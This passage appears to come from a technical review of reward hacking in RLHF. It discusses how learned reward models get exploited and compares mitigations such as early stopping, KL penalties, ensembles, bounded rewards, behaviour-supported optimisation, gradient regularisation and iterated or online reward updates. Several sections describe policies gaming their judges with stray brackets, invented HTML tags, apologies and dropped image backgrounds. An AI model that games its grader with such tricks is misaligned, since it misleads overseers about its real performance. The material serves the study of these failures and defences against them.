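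High scores are a reason for caution. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that their reward model predicted people's choices less accurately for pairs of responses that it scored highly. Training makes high-scoring responses more common.

Scoring the policy on new prompts does not reveal errors that the reward model makes on all prompts. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, used an existing reward model and one set of prompts for training, and checked the reward on a second set every five steps. This check would reveal a policy that had learned tricks for particular training prompts. But if the policy has learned to write in a way that the reward model overrates everywhere, its scores rise on both sets.

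A frozen reward does not always go wrong. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the reward is a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct, and the researchers calibrated the judge before training. They had an answer key, so they could check the reward on all 25,600 answers the policy wrote during a run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, and the policy's responses got longer without earning higher rewards. The judge's probabilities were off by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a more ordinary judge built on the same model. However, the run was short, and in 57% of the groups of eight answers the policy got all eight right or all eight wrong, which gave it almost nothing to learn from. A longer run with stronger pressure might have ended differently. Without the answer key, the researchers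 could not have ruled out reward hacking even over those 100 steps.

### Checking the policy's current outputs

The most direct check is to collect fresh human labels. A developer samples pairs of responses from the current policy, asks people to compare them, and counts how often the frozen reward model ranks them the same way. A hundred comparisons would easily expose a fall in agreement from 74% to 26%, but they are much less likely to expose a rare exploit. If 1% of responses contain one, a random sample of 100 responses misses it 37% of the time. It helps to look at high-scoring responses first, since they are more likely to contain exploits. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) similarly recommends tracking responses that get an unusually high reward but do poorly on independent checks.

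Fresh labels also fail to reveal an error if the labellers make the same mistake as the reward model. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) discusses an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF made a model's answers look substantially better to people, while their correctness stagnated or declined. More labels of the same kind would have confirmed the reward model's scores, but labellers with more time or fact-checking tools might have disagreed.

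Labels on current outputs contain no information about good responses that the policy never produces. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a gridworld where an agent should water tomatoes, but a flawed, hand-written reward function also gives it credit for visiting a sprinkler. One method tested in the paper corrects this function using comparisons between the agent's own attempts. All the attempts headed for the sprinkler, and the ones that watered more tomatoes along the way were labelled as better. Each correction therefore raised the reward for the tomatoes on that route, and the agent never looked for the others.

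A second reward model is cheaper than human labels, and it can score every response. Gao and colleagues' gold model played this role in their experiments. It works to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Suppose a response's score on the first model is the sum of its true quality, an error that both models share and an error that only the first model makes. All three are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second model has the same shared error and an independent error of its own. The best of 100 responses by the first model's score then has the following averages:

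| Measure | Average for the chosen response |
|---|---|
| Score on the first model | 4.35 |
| Score on the second model | 2.90 |
| True quality | 1.45 |

The second model shares half of the exaggeration in the first model's score, so comparing the two scores exposes only the other half. Two models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors, because both learn the false patterns in the data. The check also becomes less reliable if the developer keeps using the second model's score to choose between training runs, since that selects for its errors too.

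Developers can check a policy by its task outcomes, which do not depend on anyone's impression of a response. They can run its code, compare its mathematical answers with a key, or test it on unrelated benchmarks. *Rufus-Air* describes an early attempt in which the model trained on an unfiltered set of prompts and got noticeably worse at other things, especially coding. Its developers could not have seen this from the reward model's scores. But learned rewards are most useful for tasks whose outcomes no one can score. For example, a test of coding or arithmetic would not have caught ChatGPT's goblins.

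### Training a new policy on the finished reward

A developer can also test a reward model by freezing it after it has finished training and using it to train a new policy from scratch. If the new policy behaves badly but the original one behaved well, the reward model probably contains errors that the original policy never encountered.

This is most useful when the reward model and the original policy were trained together. The reward model then only has to be right about what the policy is currently doing and what it is likely to try next. It can be badly wrong about behaviour the policy abandoned long ago, or never tried, without doing any harm. Co-training can therefore hide errors too, and a well-behaved policy is weak evidence that its reward model is correct.

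Many different reward functions can produce the same behaviour in one environment, so a learned one can be wrong and still work there by luck. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained a reward function on an expert's behaviour in a gridworld where the agent's task is to reach and cover a goal block. The learned function differed from the true reward. In a new environment with an object that destroys goals, an agent following it would have gone to that object and earned a true reward of zero.

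Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found an error of this kind in their tomato gridworld, this time with a reward learned entirely from comparisons. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward model had seen many pairs in which the agent that visited more tomatoes was the better one. It learned to reward the agent every time it entered a tomato's square, whereas the true reward function rewards only the first visit. The next policy stayed on a single tomato's square. The comparisons were consistent with both rules, so the error became visible only when a policy optimised the learned reward.

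#### Retraining experiments in Atari and simulated robots

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) were among the first to try this test, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They learned rewards for Atari games from comparisons and recordings of expert play, with the games' own scores as a true reward to check against. To look for reward hacking, they froze the learned rewards and trained new policies on them. According to McKinney and colleagues, new policies failed in some of these experiments too, but the paper spent only half a page on the test and did not examine what makes failures more or less likely.

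McKinney and colleagues studied that question using HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. In each run, the reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of short clips, collected in 50 rounds, while the agent trained between rounds. A program used the true reward to choose the better clip, with some random error. The researchers varied the agent's total training, up to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons fixed. Then they froze each reward model and trained new agents on it from random parameters with the same algorithm. For each length of training, they learned ten reward models and trained five new agents on each.

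When the original agents trained for longer, they did better, but the new agents did worse. With 8 million steps in total, an agent trains for 160,000 steps between rounds of comparisons, compared with 20,000 when the total is 1 million. It soon runs well, so most comparisons are then between two good runs. The clips from the shorter training covered the range from bad to good much more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfits to good runs and gives poor guidance to a beginner, but they did not test this directly, for example by adding comparisons of bad runs.

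A second experiment uses a grid of 20 by 20 squares, divided by a wall with a narrow gap, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inside half. The original agents mostly stayed inside, so there were few comparisons from the outside half, and the reward model sometimes gave squares there very high scores by accident. McKinney and colleagues calculated a near-optimal policy for each frozen reward instead of training one, which rules out bad luck in training as a cause of poor results. With a single reward model, some of the new policies did much better than the original agents, but nearly as many did much worse and earned almost no reward.

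When the reward was the average of five models, every new policy did at least as well as the agent that had trained alongside the reward. The five models gave similar scores where they had data. Averaging reduced the accidental high scores elsewhere, because they fell on different squares in different models. The original agents performed about the same with one model as with five, so their performance alone would not have shown the benefit of averaging.

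The test can also miss errors, because a new policy passes as long as none of them changes which actions are best. On a smaller grid, longer training did not noticeably hurt the new policies, but direct measurements showed that the learned reward began to move further from the true one after 400,000 steps.

If the new policy fails the test by earning a high learned reward and a low true reward, it has found an error in the learned reward. If it earns little of either, it may have failed to learn, and the developer should try other random seeds before concluding that the learned reward is wrong. Language models usually have no true reward, so the developer would need the checks described above. The new policy for a language model would also normally start from the fine-tuned model rather than from random parameters, which makes the test easier to pass.

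#### Retraining on a repaired reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran the same test on rewards that they had deliberately corrected. Their method starts from a hand-written reward $r_{\text{proxy}}$ and learns a correction $g$ from comparisons:

$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, collects comparisons between its behaviour and that of a reference policy (such as one that imitates past human decisions), and then updates $g$. The training keeps $g$ close to zero where the hand-written reward already ranks the two behaviours correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the training favours lowering the reward for the worse behaviour over raising it for the better one. This removes the incentive for an exploit without training the next policy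 to treat the reference policy's habits as ideal.

After the last round, they froze the repaired reward and used it to train new policies with three random seeds. They trained these policies for longer than those in the repair rounds.

| Task | What the original reward encouraged | New policies, same length of training | New policies, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway traffic | Self-driving cars block the on-ramp to keep the average speed high | Near-optimal | No worse |
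| Pandemic rules | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | Near-optimal | Better |
| Insulin doses | Low treatment costs at the expense of the patient's health | Near-optimal | Eventually worse |

The repaired rewards therefore passed the test that McKinney's rewards had often failed, at least for the amount of training used in the repair. The insulin task shows that this does not guarantee they would pass after longer training. A likely reason is that the comparisons covered only the behaviour of policies trained for a limited number of steps, and a policy trained for much longer finds behaviour that no one has compared.

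Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for as many steps as the policies in the repair rounds were trained. If training had stopped there, the pandemic policies would have performed somewhat worse, but the insulin policies would have avoided their decline. A developer can't tell from the frozen reward's score which case applies.

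## Limiting the policy so that a frozen reward stays usable

A frozen reward model can be good enough if the policy keeps producing the kinds of response that the model scores accurately. Developers can limit the policy to such responses in several ways, and the simplest is to stop training before its responses change too much.

### Stopping early

To stop early, a developer saves copies of the policy during training, scores each with a judge that is not part of the reward, and keeps the best one. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open language model, on a frozen reward model that picked the preferred response about 70% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, compared the policy's responses with the starting model's.

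On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that adjusts for response length, the best checkpoint from an ordinary PPO run won 70.5% of the comparisons, but the final checkpoint won only 0.1%. The final policy answered a request for slides about chip design with phrases such as "enchanting architectural mosaics".

The proxy reward kept rising throughout, but hacking in this setup tended to begin once it passed about 6, which suggests stopping at a fixed score. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested a similar method, constrained PPO. They ran ordinary PPO several times to find the proxy reward at which the gold reward peaked, then trained a new policy to stay below that level. The proxy reward stayed near the limit, but the gold reward kept changing. A policy can presumably replace one way of earning a given score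 with another, so the developer still needs the independent judge.

### What a KL penalty changes

When Fu and colleagues raised the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, the policy's proxy reward fell and its win rate rose. But a KL penalty also slows training, and Gao and colleagues had found that it had much the same effect as stopping early.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) came to a similar conclusion about diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. The policies hacked rewards learned from human preferences by settling on a few styles and colours. They hacked automatic checks, such as whether the image contains the objects in the prompt, by leaving out backgrounds. The reward rose more slowly with a KL penalty, but runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking once they reached comparable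 rewards, so the penalty mainly delayed the hacking.

This is a brief observation without measurements. If it held in general, a developer could drop the penalty, stop sooner and get the same result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports results that don't fit the observation. The researchers stopped all their chat runs early, and a 3-billion-parameter model still reached a win rate of 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% without one. With the penalty, the win rates of two smaller models rose by 4 and 6 points. Part of the gain may come from tuning, since the researchers tried several penalty strengths and kept the best.

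They also tested a penalty with a moving reference. Every 200 steps or so, they replaced the reference model with the current policy, which they call a reference reset. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the policy after $k$ rounds is

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{k-1}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,k\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original reference model. Five rounds with $\beta$ at 0.3 therefore have the same optimum as one long round with $\beta$ at 0.06. In theory resets only weaken the penalty. In practice, a run with resets and a run without them had similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward.

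| | Liang and colleagues | Ackermann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Generating images | Summarising Reddit posts |
| Runs compared | KL penalty and no penalty | KL penalty with resets and with a fixed reference |
| Result at similar proxy reward | Similar hacking | Higher gold reward with resets |
| Evidence | A description of the images | Scores from an 8-billion-parameter gold model |

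The two findings can both be true because the experiments compare different things. A penalty for distance from a fixed starting point may mostly delay hacking, while a different way of reaching the same score leads to better responses. The measured result deserves more weight. Resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%. They also helped two of the three other models tested, but not the third, which already won 82.5% of comparisons. In earlier work on off-policy correction, Ackermann also found that updating the reference model helped while the reward stayed frozen.

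### Pessimistic ensembles

Another approach is to train several reward models and trust a high score only if they agree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues proposed this for RLHF in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). One of their scores subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average of $k$ reward models:

$$R(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2, \qquad \bar r(x,y)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(x,y)$$

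The sum divided by $k$ is the variance of the scores, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A simpler version uses the lowest of the $k$ scores, which protects the policy from an exploit unless all $k$ models overrate it.

The table applies both to four invented responses, with four reward models and $\lambda$ set to 1.

| Response | True quality | Scores from the four models | Average | Average minus variance | Lowest score |
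|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 1.0 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.9 |
| Exploit of one model | 0.2 | 4.0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.15 | −1.56 | 0.1 |
| Exploit of all four | 0.2 | 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.05 | 2.04 | 1.9 |
| Better answer of an unusual kind | 2.0 | 3.0, 1.0, 2.5, 0.8 | 1.83 | 0.93 | 0.8 |

A plain average ranks the first exploit above the ordinary honest answer, and both pessimistic scores correct this. Neither corrects the ranking of the exploit that works on all four models, because all four give it similarly high scores. Both also rank the best answer below the ordinary honest one, because the models' scores for the best answer vary more.

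Dai and colleagues tested both pessimistic scores with four reward models and report that overoptimisation remained a problem. They suggest that all the models overrate the same unfamiliar responses, which the policy produces more often as training goes on.

Rewards that measure different things should share fewer errors. When Liang and colleagues trained an image generator only to include the right objects, it dropped the backgrounds. Adding a reward learned from human preferences brought back richer scenes. The added reward delayed the hacking but did not prevent it, and they still recommend stopping early. Each reward also improved more slowly. After 300 iterations, an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, scored 0.50 on the object test when trained on three rewards and 0.64 when trained on that test alone.

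### Bounding the reward

Fu and colleagues keep a single reward model but limit how much a very high score can earn. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), has the reference model write $M$ responses to the same prompt. The frozen reward model scores these as well as the policy's response, and the policy receives

$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m})\big)$$

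Each term is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the policy's response to that reference response. The result always lies between 0 and 1. With one reference response, a lead of 3 points gives a reward of 0.95, and a lead of 10 points gives 0.99995. The policy therefore gains a lot from improving at first and very little from turning a high score into an extreme one. Smaller rewards also make the value function easier to train. One reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten, but applying the sigmoid to the raw score, without any reference, did much worse.

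The researchers compared PAR with other ways of changing the reward. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates for the policy after one pass through the prompts and for the copy that did best on a separate set of test prompts.

| Method | What it does | End of training | Best copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | Uses the raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipping | Keeps the score within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% | 70.6% |
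| WARM | Averages the weights of five reward models into one | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Min-max scaling | Rescales the score by the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | Applies the sigmoid above | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR did best at the end of training, and it was the only one of the three successful methods that held up over a second pass. But the best copies were nearly equal, so PAR did not produce a better policy than ordinary PPO stopped at the right time. PAR instead lets the developer stop at almost any point and still have a good policy, which is useful when independent evaluation is too expensive to run on more than a few copies.

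PAR does not change which response ranks highest. Suppose a good answer scores 3 points above the reference and a worthless exploit scores 10 above it. PAR shrinks the gap between them from 7 points to 0.047. But the experiments used a KL coefficient of only 0.005, and at that setting even this small gap multiplies the exploit's odds by about 13,000 at the optimum. If the policy started with one exploit per 1,000 responses and otherwise gave the good answer, 93% of its responses would end up being exploits. Fu and colleagues accept that hacking is unavoidable if training goes on long enough.

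### Staying within the reward model's data

The policy's responses need to resemble those the reward model was trained on, but a KL penalty measures only the policy's distance from its starting point. Dai and colleagues try to measure the resemblance directly in a method called behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO). They give the reward model a second output, which learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in the reward model's training responses. If this output gives a token almost no probability, the token is unsupported, meaning that the training data contains nothing like it at that point in a response.

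BSPO then changes the value function. Let $b(a\mid s)$ be the predicted probability of token $a$ after the text $s$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the reward the policy can expect if it writes that token. Training fits $Q$ to the rule

$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } b(a\mid s) > \epsilon \\[4pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the text with the new token added, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\epsilon$ is a very small threshold and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value. An unsupported token gets this lowest value however highly the reward model scores the finished response, so the policy learns to avoid it. Once the policy writes only supported tokens, their values are the same as in ordinary training. The policy can therefore move a long way from its starting point, provided it stays within the data.

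To test whether support predicts accuracy, the researchers collected responses from throughout training and paired each with a response from the starting model. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% when they contained at least one unsupported token. Guessing would give 50%. A small drift in the policy can make many more responses contain an unsupported token. In a response of 200 tokens, a 0.1% chance of an unsupported token at each position affects about 18% of responses, and a 1% chance affects 87%.

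Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on proxy reward models of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters. With BSPO, the gold reward rose along with the proxy reward for all three proxies and ended higher than with ordinary PPO, a KL penalty, constrained PPO or either ensemble. The number of unsupported tokens stayed low with BSPO but rose sharply when the other methods overoptimised. BSPO also avoided overoptimisation at KL distances where runs with a KL penalty had already failed.

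These results are strong, but they were measured with a gold model rather than human judges. The method also does not correct errors within the data. If apologies are common in the preferred responses, every token of an apology is supported, and the policy can learn to apologise as much as the reward model rewards. Dai and colleagues say that BSPO assumes a well-trained reward model, and that a new prompt may be so unlike the old ones that no response to it has support. They prove that the policy keeps improving until it is the best one the data supports, but only as measured by the reward model's scores.

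### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann and colleagues start from the idea that exploits are often fragile, in that a small change to a response can greatly change its score. Suppose two responses differ only by a few stray brackets, so their true rewards are within 0.5 points of each other, but the reward model scores them more than 3 points apart. People would prefer the higher-scoring response at most 62% of the time, while the reward model predicts more than 95%. If a tenth of the pairs the policy produces are like this, the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss is at least 0.02 higher than it would be with the true rewards.

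Gradient regularisation steers the policy away from such places. Let $J(\phi)$ be the average proxy reward of a policy with parameters $\phi$. Training then maximises

$$J(\phi) - c\,\big\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\big\|^2$$

The gradient $\nabla_\phi J$ measures how quickly the reward changes as the parameters change, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. Tripling the slope makes the penalty nine times as large, so training favours gradual gains over sudden ones. To apply the penalty, the researchers compute the gradient, take a tiny trial step along it, recompute the gradient on the same responses, and use the difference to correct the update. In one experiment this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

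The proof that links flat regions to accurate rewards assumes continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, and does not cover text, so the experiments are the main evidence. In a run with reference resets, the gradient and the reward model's loss fell together late in each round, which may explain why resets help. With strong regularisation, the frozen reward model fitted the gold model's preferences better on the policy's new outputs than it had at the start.

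The table shows win rates on chat prompts for Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preference labels and also judged the results.

| Limit on the policy | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

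Gradient regularisation did best at every size. When the researchers repeated the 1.5B experiment twice from the beginning, gradient regularisation did best once and came second to resets once, in the run with the most accurate reward model. Its advantage was largest when the reward model was weak.

It also helped when the reward came from a language model used as a judge. The policies solved school mathematics problems, and a small judge that was given the correct answer scored their solutions. For comparison, other policies were trained on an exact check of the answer. Both rewards added points for correct formatting.

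| Limit on the policy | 0.5B, exact check | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, exact check | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without a limit, policies learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. Fu and colleagues saw no hacking when they trained with an algorithm that has no value function, and they suggest that leaving it out helps. But the mathematics policies also trained without a value function, so leaving it out does not reliably prevent hacking.

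Gradient regularisation relies on exploits being sharp. Ackermann and colleagues warn that if a reward model has a broad, flat region of wrong scores, the method could lead the policy into it, and a low gradient would be falsely reassuring, though they did not see this happen. A reward model that slightly overrates every extra sentence might be an example, since the policy could exploit it gradually.

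### The cost of a tighter limit

The mathematics results show that limiting the policy can lower its accuracy. With the exact check as the reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%, because it held back a policy that was mostly learning the right thing. The researchers did not tune the penalty for this task, so a weaker one might have done less harm. But with the judge as the reward, the same penalty kept the larger model from collapsing. A developer who doesn't know how accurate the reward is therefore can't tell how tight the limit should be.

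Gradient regularisation can also block improvement when it is too strong. In a test on summaries, with one run per setting, increasing its strength about threefold raised the win rate from 48.7% to 58.4%, but increasing it another tenfold lowered the win rate to 47.6%. BSPO blocks improvement by ruling out a better kind of answer if the comparisons contained nothing like it.

None of these methods corrects the reward. A reward model that scores an exploit above an honest answer will still do so after the policy is trained, and the next policy trained on it can learn the same exploit. Correcting the reward model requires new information about which response is better.

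## Updating the reward instead of freezing it

A developer correcting a reward model during training must decide how often to update it and where to get new labels. The slowest schedule retrains the reward model between complete rounds of policy training, and the fastest updates it several times per policy update. Updated rewards have outperformed frozen ones in several experiments, but the updated reward usually also had information that the frozen one lacked.

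### Retraining between rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training with a policy of 410 million parameters. A gold model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the labellers. The proxy reward models had 70 million parameters in most experiments and 160 million in the rest. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. The researchers trained a new reward model on the comparisons, always starting from the same pretrained network, then froze it while the policy trained for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty.

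A developer who follows this procedure has to choose which comparisons and reward models to use, and where the policy starts. The table shows what the researchers tried.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the new reward model | Newest round only; all rounds pooled; a sample from all rounds, the same size as one round | Pooling did best, and the sample did slightly better than the newest round alone |
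| Reward for the policy | Newest reward model; average or lowest score of all models so far; one model with their averaged weights | Little difference with the small models; with the larger ones, the average and lowest scores nearly matched pooling |
| Starting point of the policy | Original fine-tuned model; previous round's policy; a point between the previous round's start and end | Restarting from the original model was the most reliable |

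In round one, the policy's gold reward fell below zero once its KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. In round four, policies that had restarted from the original model still had a positive gold reward at that divergence, regardless of which comparisons their reward model was trained on.

The most informative result comes from the reward model trained on only the newest comparisons. In round four, it learned from 1,000 comparisons, as in round one, and the policy started from the same place, but the responses being compared now came from a policy that had already trained on a learned reward. Comparing optimised responses therefore prevented the collapse without a larger training set. The researchers ran this version only four times, compared with eight for the others.

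The advantage of pooling is harder to interpret. By round four the pooled set contained 4,000 comparisons, and training on a sample of 1,000 from all four rounds worked only slightly better than training on the newest 1,000. Most of the benefit probably came from having more data, as Wolf and colleagues also suggest. A frozen reward trained on 4,000 comparisons of the original model's outputs would have been a fairer baseline, but their main experiments do not include one. Discarding the old comparisons did much less harm here than in the earlier invented example, where the policy alternated between two exploits forever.

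A policy that had overoptimised was hard to repair, even with new comparisons and a new reward model. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in round two, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses after so much training. Restarting avoids the problem but discards everything the policy has learned. Starting from an intermediate point led to steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

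For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. The reward is frozen within each round, so it still goes out of date before the round ends. Wolf and colleagues measured this by comparing the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. In every round, the two distributions first moved closer together as the policy began to write the kind of response found in the new comparisons, then moved apart as the policy changed further.

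*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports the same pattern for language models that carry out multi-step tasks. Its method also retrains the reward model between rounds. With a reward model trained on 10,000 attempts, the reward on validation tasks kept rising during policy training, while the success rate peaked and then fell.

### Updating at every step with a trusted checker

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model at every step of policy training. The tasks are mathematics problems with known answers. The reward model takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's response as input, and outputs the probability that the response is correct.

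Each training step updates the policy and then the reward model. The policy writes 16 responses to each question, the reward model scores them, and the policy trains on the scores, rescaled within each group of 16. The method then picks a response that Math-Verify, a rule-based program, marks as correct. A second language model rewrites this response to reach a wrong answer, and Math-Verify confirms that the new version is not correct. The reward model trains on the pair with the Bradley-Terry loss, so that the correct version scores higher. If the method cannot construct a valid pair for a question, it skips the update for that question.

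The design follows from the way the checker fails. Hong and colleagues tested it on 1,098 responses with known labels.

| | Checker says correct | Checker says wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Actually correct | 345 | 204 |
| Actually wrong | 15 | 534 |

The checker has 96% precision (345 of the 360 responses it accepts are correct) but only 63% recall (it accepts 345 of the 549 correct responses), because it often cannot find an answer in an unusual format. More than a quarter of the responses it rejects are correct. Hong and colleagues therefore take only correct examples from the policy's responses and construct the incorrect ones.

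The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Before training | Checker as the reward | Frozen reward model | Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.1% | 76.4% | 30.8% | 77.0% |
| SVAMP | 84.6% | 87.3% | 72.0% | 87.7% |
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 57.6% | 29.7% | 58.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 20.2% | 23.3% | 1.4% | 23.2% |
| Math Odyssey | 39.3% | 42.8% | 11.9% | 44.2% |
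| Average of the five | 54.6% | 57.5% | 29.2% | 58.0% |

The paper prints 38.91% as the average for the frozen reward model, but this is not the average of the five scores in that row. A small Llama model followed the same pattern. On MATH500, its accuracy fell from 29.6% to 20.7% with the frozen reward model and rose to 34.9% with Cooper.

With the frozen reward, the policy's accuracy on MATH500 reached about 58% before collapsing around step 120, when its average reward jumped to nearly 1. Cooper's average reward stayed around 0.5. A developer who stopped the frozen-reward run just before the collapse would have had a policy about as good as Cooper's final one.

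Cooper also had an advantage in this comparison, because its reward model received the checker's verdicts on the policy's current responses throughout training, while the frozen reward model received none. When Hong and colleagues used the checker alone as the reward, the policy came within half a point of Cooper on average. The results therefore show that a continuing supply of trusted verdicts prevents the collapse, but not how much an updated reward model adds to those verdicts.

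It is not entirely clear how the updates prevented hacking. Every wrong example is an edited version of a correct response, so the reward model never trains on the policy's own exploits labelled as wrong. The updates can make a correct answer count for more relative to everything else in the response. This was apparently enough to prevent hacking, but it might not be enough to offset an exploit that earned a very large bonus.

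The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set stayed near 89.7% throughout the run, compared with 89.4% before policy training began. Hong and colleagues present this as evidence that the updates were stable. But the frozen reward model, which the policy exploited badly, had almost the same accuracy on the same test, so the test is a poor measure of whether a reward model can resist exploitation.

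### Updating without new labels

Huang and colleagues, whose reward model overrated apologies, propose R2M, a method that updates the reward at every step without new labels. It gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states (its internal activations). They found that two responses with the same preference label tend to have more similar hidden states than two with different labels, especially in the deeper layers. They concluded that the hidden states contain information about quality that an ordinary reward model misses.

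An ordinary reward model converts each response into a vector, $H$, and a small final layer called the scoring head turns the vector into a score. R2M adds a module that extracts information from the policy's hidden states and produces a second vector, $\hat H$. The scoring head then reads a mixture of the two:

$$H_{\text{final}} = (1-\omega_t)\,\hat H + \omega_t H, \qquad \omega_t = \max\!\Big(\tfrac12\cos\tfrac{\pi t}{T}+\tfrac12,\ \Omega\Big)$$

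Here $t$ is the current step, $T$ is the total number of steps, and $\Omega$ is the lowest weight $H$ can have. At the start, $\omega_t$ is 1, so the hidden states have no effect. Halfway through the run, the two vectors have equal weight, unless $\Omega$ is above one half.

After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, labels the highest as preferred, and trains the reward model on the pair. An extra loss term spreads the scores within each group of responses further apart. The updates take little compute because they change only the new module and the scoring head, while the language model that makes up the rest of the reward model stays frozen.

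These labels come from the reward model's own scores, so on their own they would reinforce its errors. In the earlier example of four responses, the vague answer with an apology scored highest and the vague answer without one scored lowest. An update on this pair would make the reward model score apologies even higher, so any correction has to come from the hidden states.

Several variants help to separate the parts of the method. The table shows win rates for policies trained with RLOO.

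| Reward | Chat, Llama 3 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 22.6% | 42.3% |
| Ordinary frozen reward model | 30.2% | 75.3% |
| Frozen after extra training on preference data | 32.2% | 67.3% |
| Hidden states added, nothing updated | 27.4% | 50.6% |
| Scoring head updated, no hidden states | 31.8% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 38.2% | 81.6% |

Updating only the scoring head helped slightly on chat but hurt performance considerably on summaries. Huang and colleagues attribute the limited benefit to this variant's labels, which are the original reward model's own scores. Updating at every step is therefore not an improvement in itself.

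The variant with frozen feedback is a weaker test than it seems, because the module that reads the hidden states was untrained and added something close to noise to the score. In a chat experiment that replaced the hidden states with random noise, the win rate was 26.4%, about the same as with frozen feedback. The table does not include a version that trains the module and then freezes it, so we can't tell whether R2M's gain comes from the hidden states, the continuing updates or the combination of the two.

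After the Llama run, the reward model picked the preferred response in 78.6% of pairs from a standard preference dataset, compared with 72.3% for the original. That is a surprising gain for a method with no outside labels, and it supports the claim that hidden states carry useful information. But the reward also shifts as the policy trains, as it does with a probe on the policy's activations.

### Rewards for individual steps

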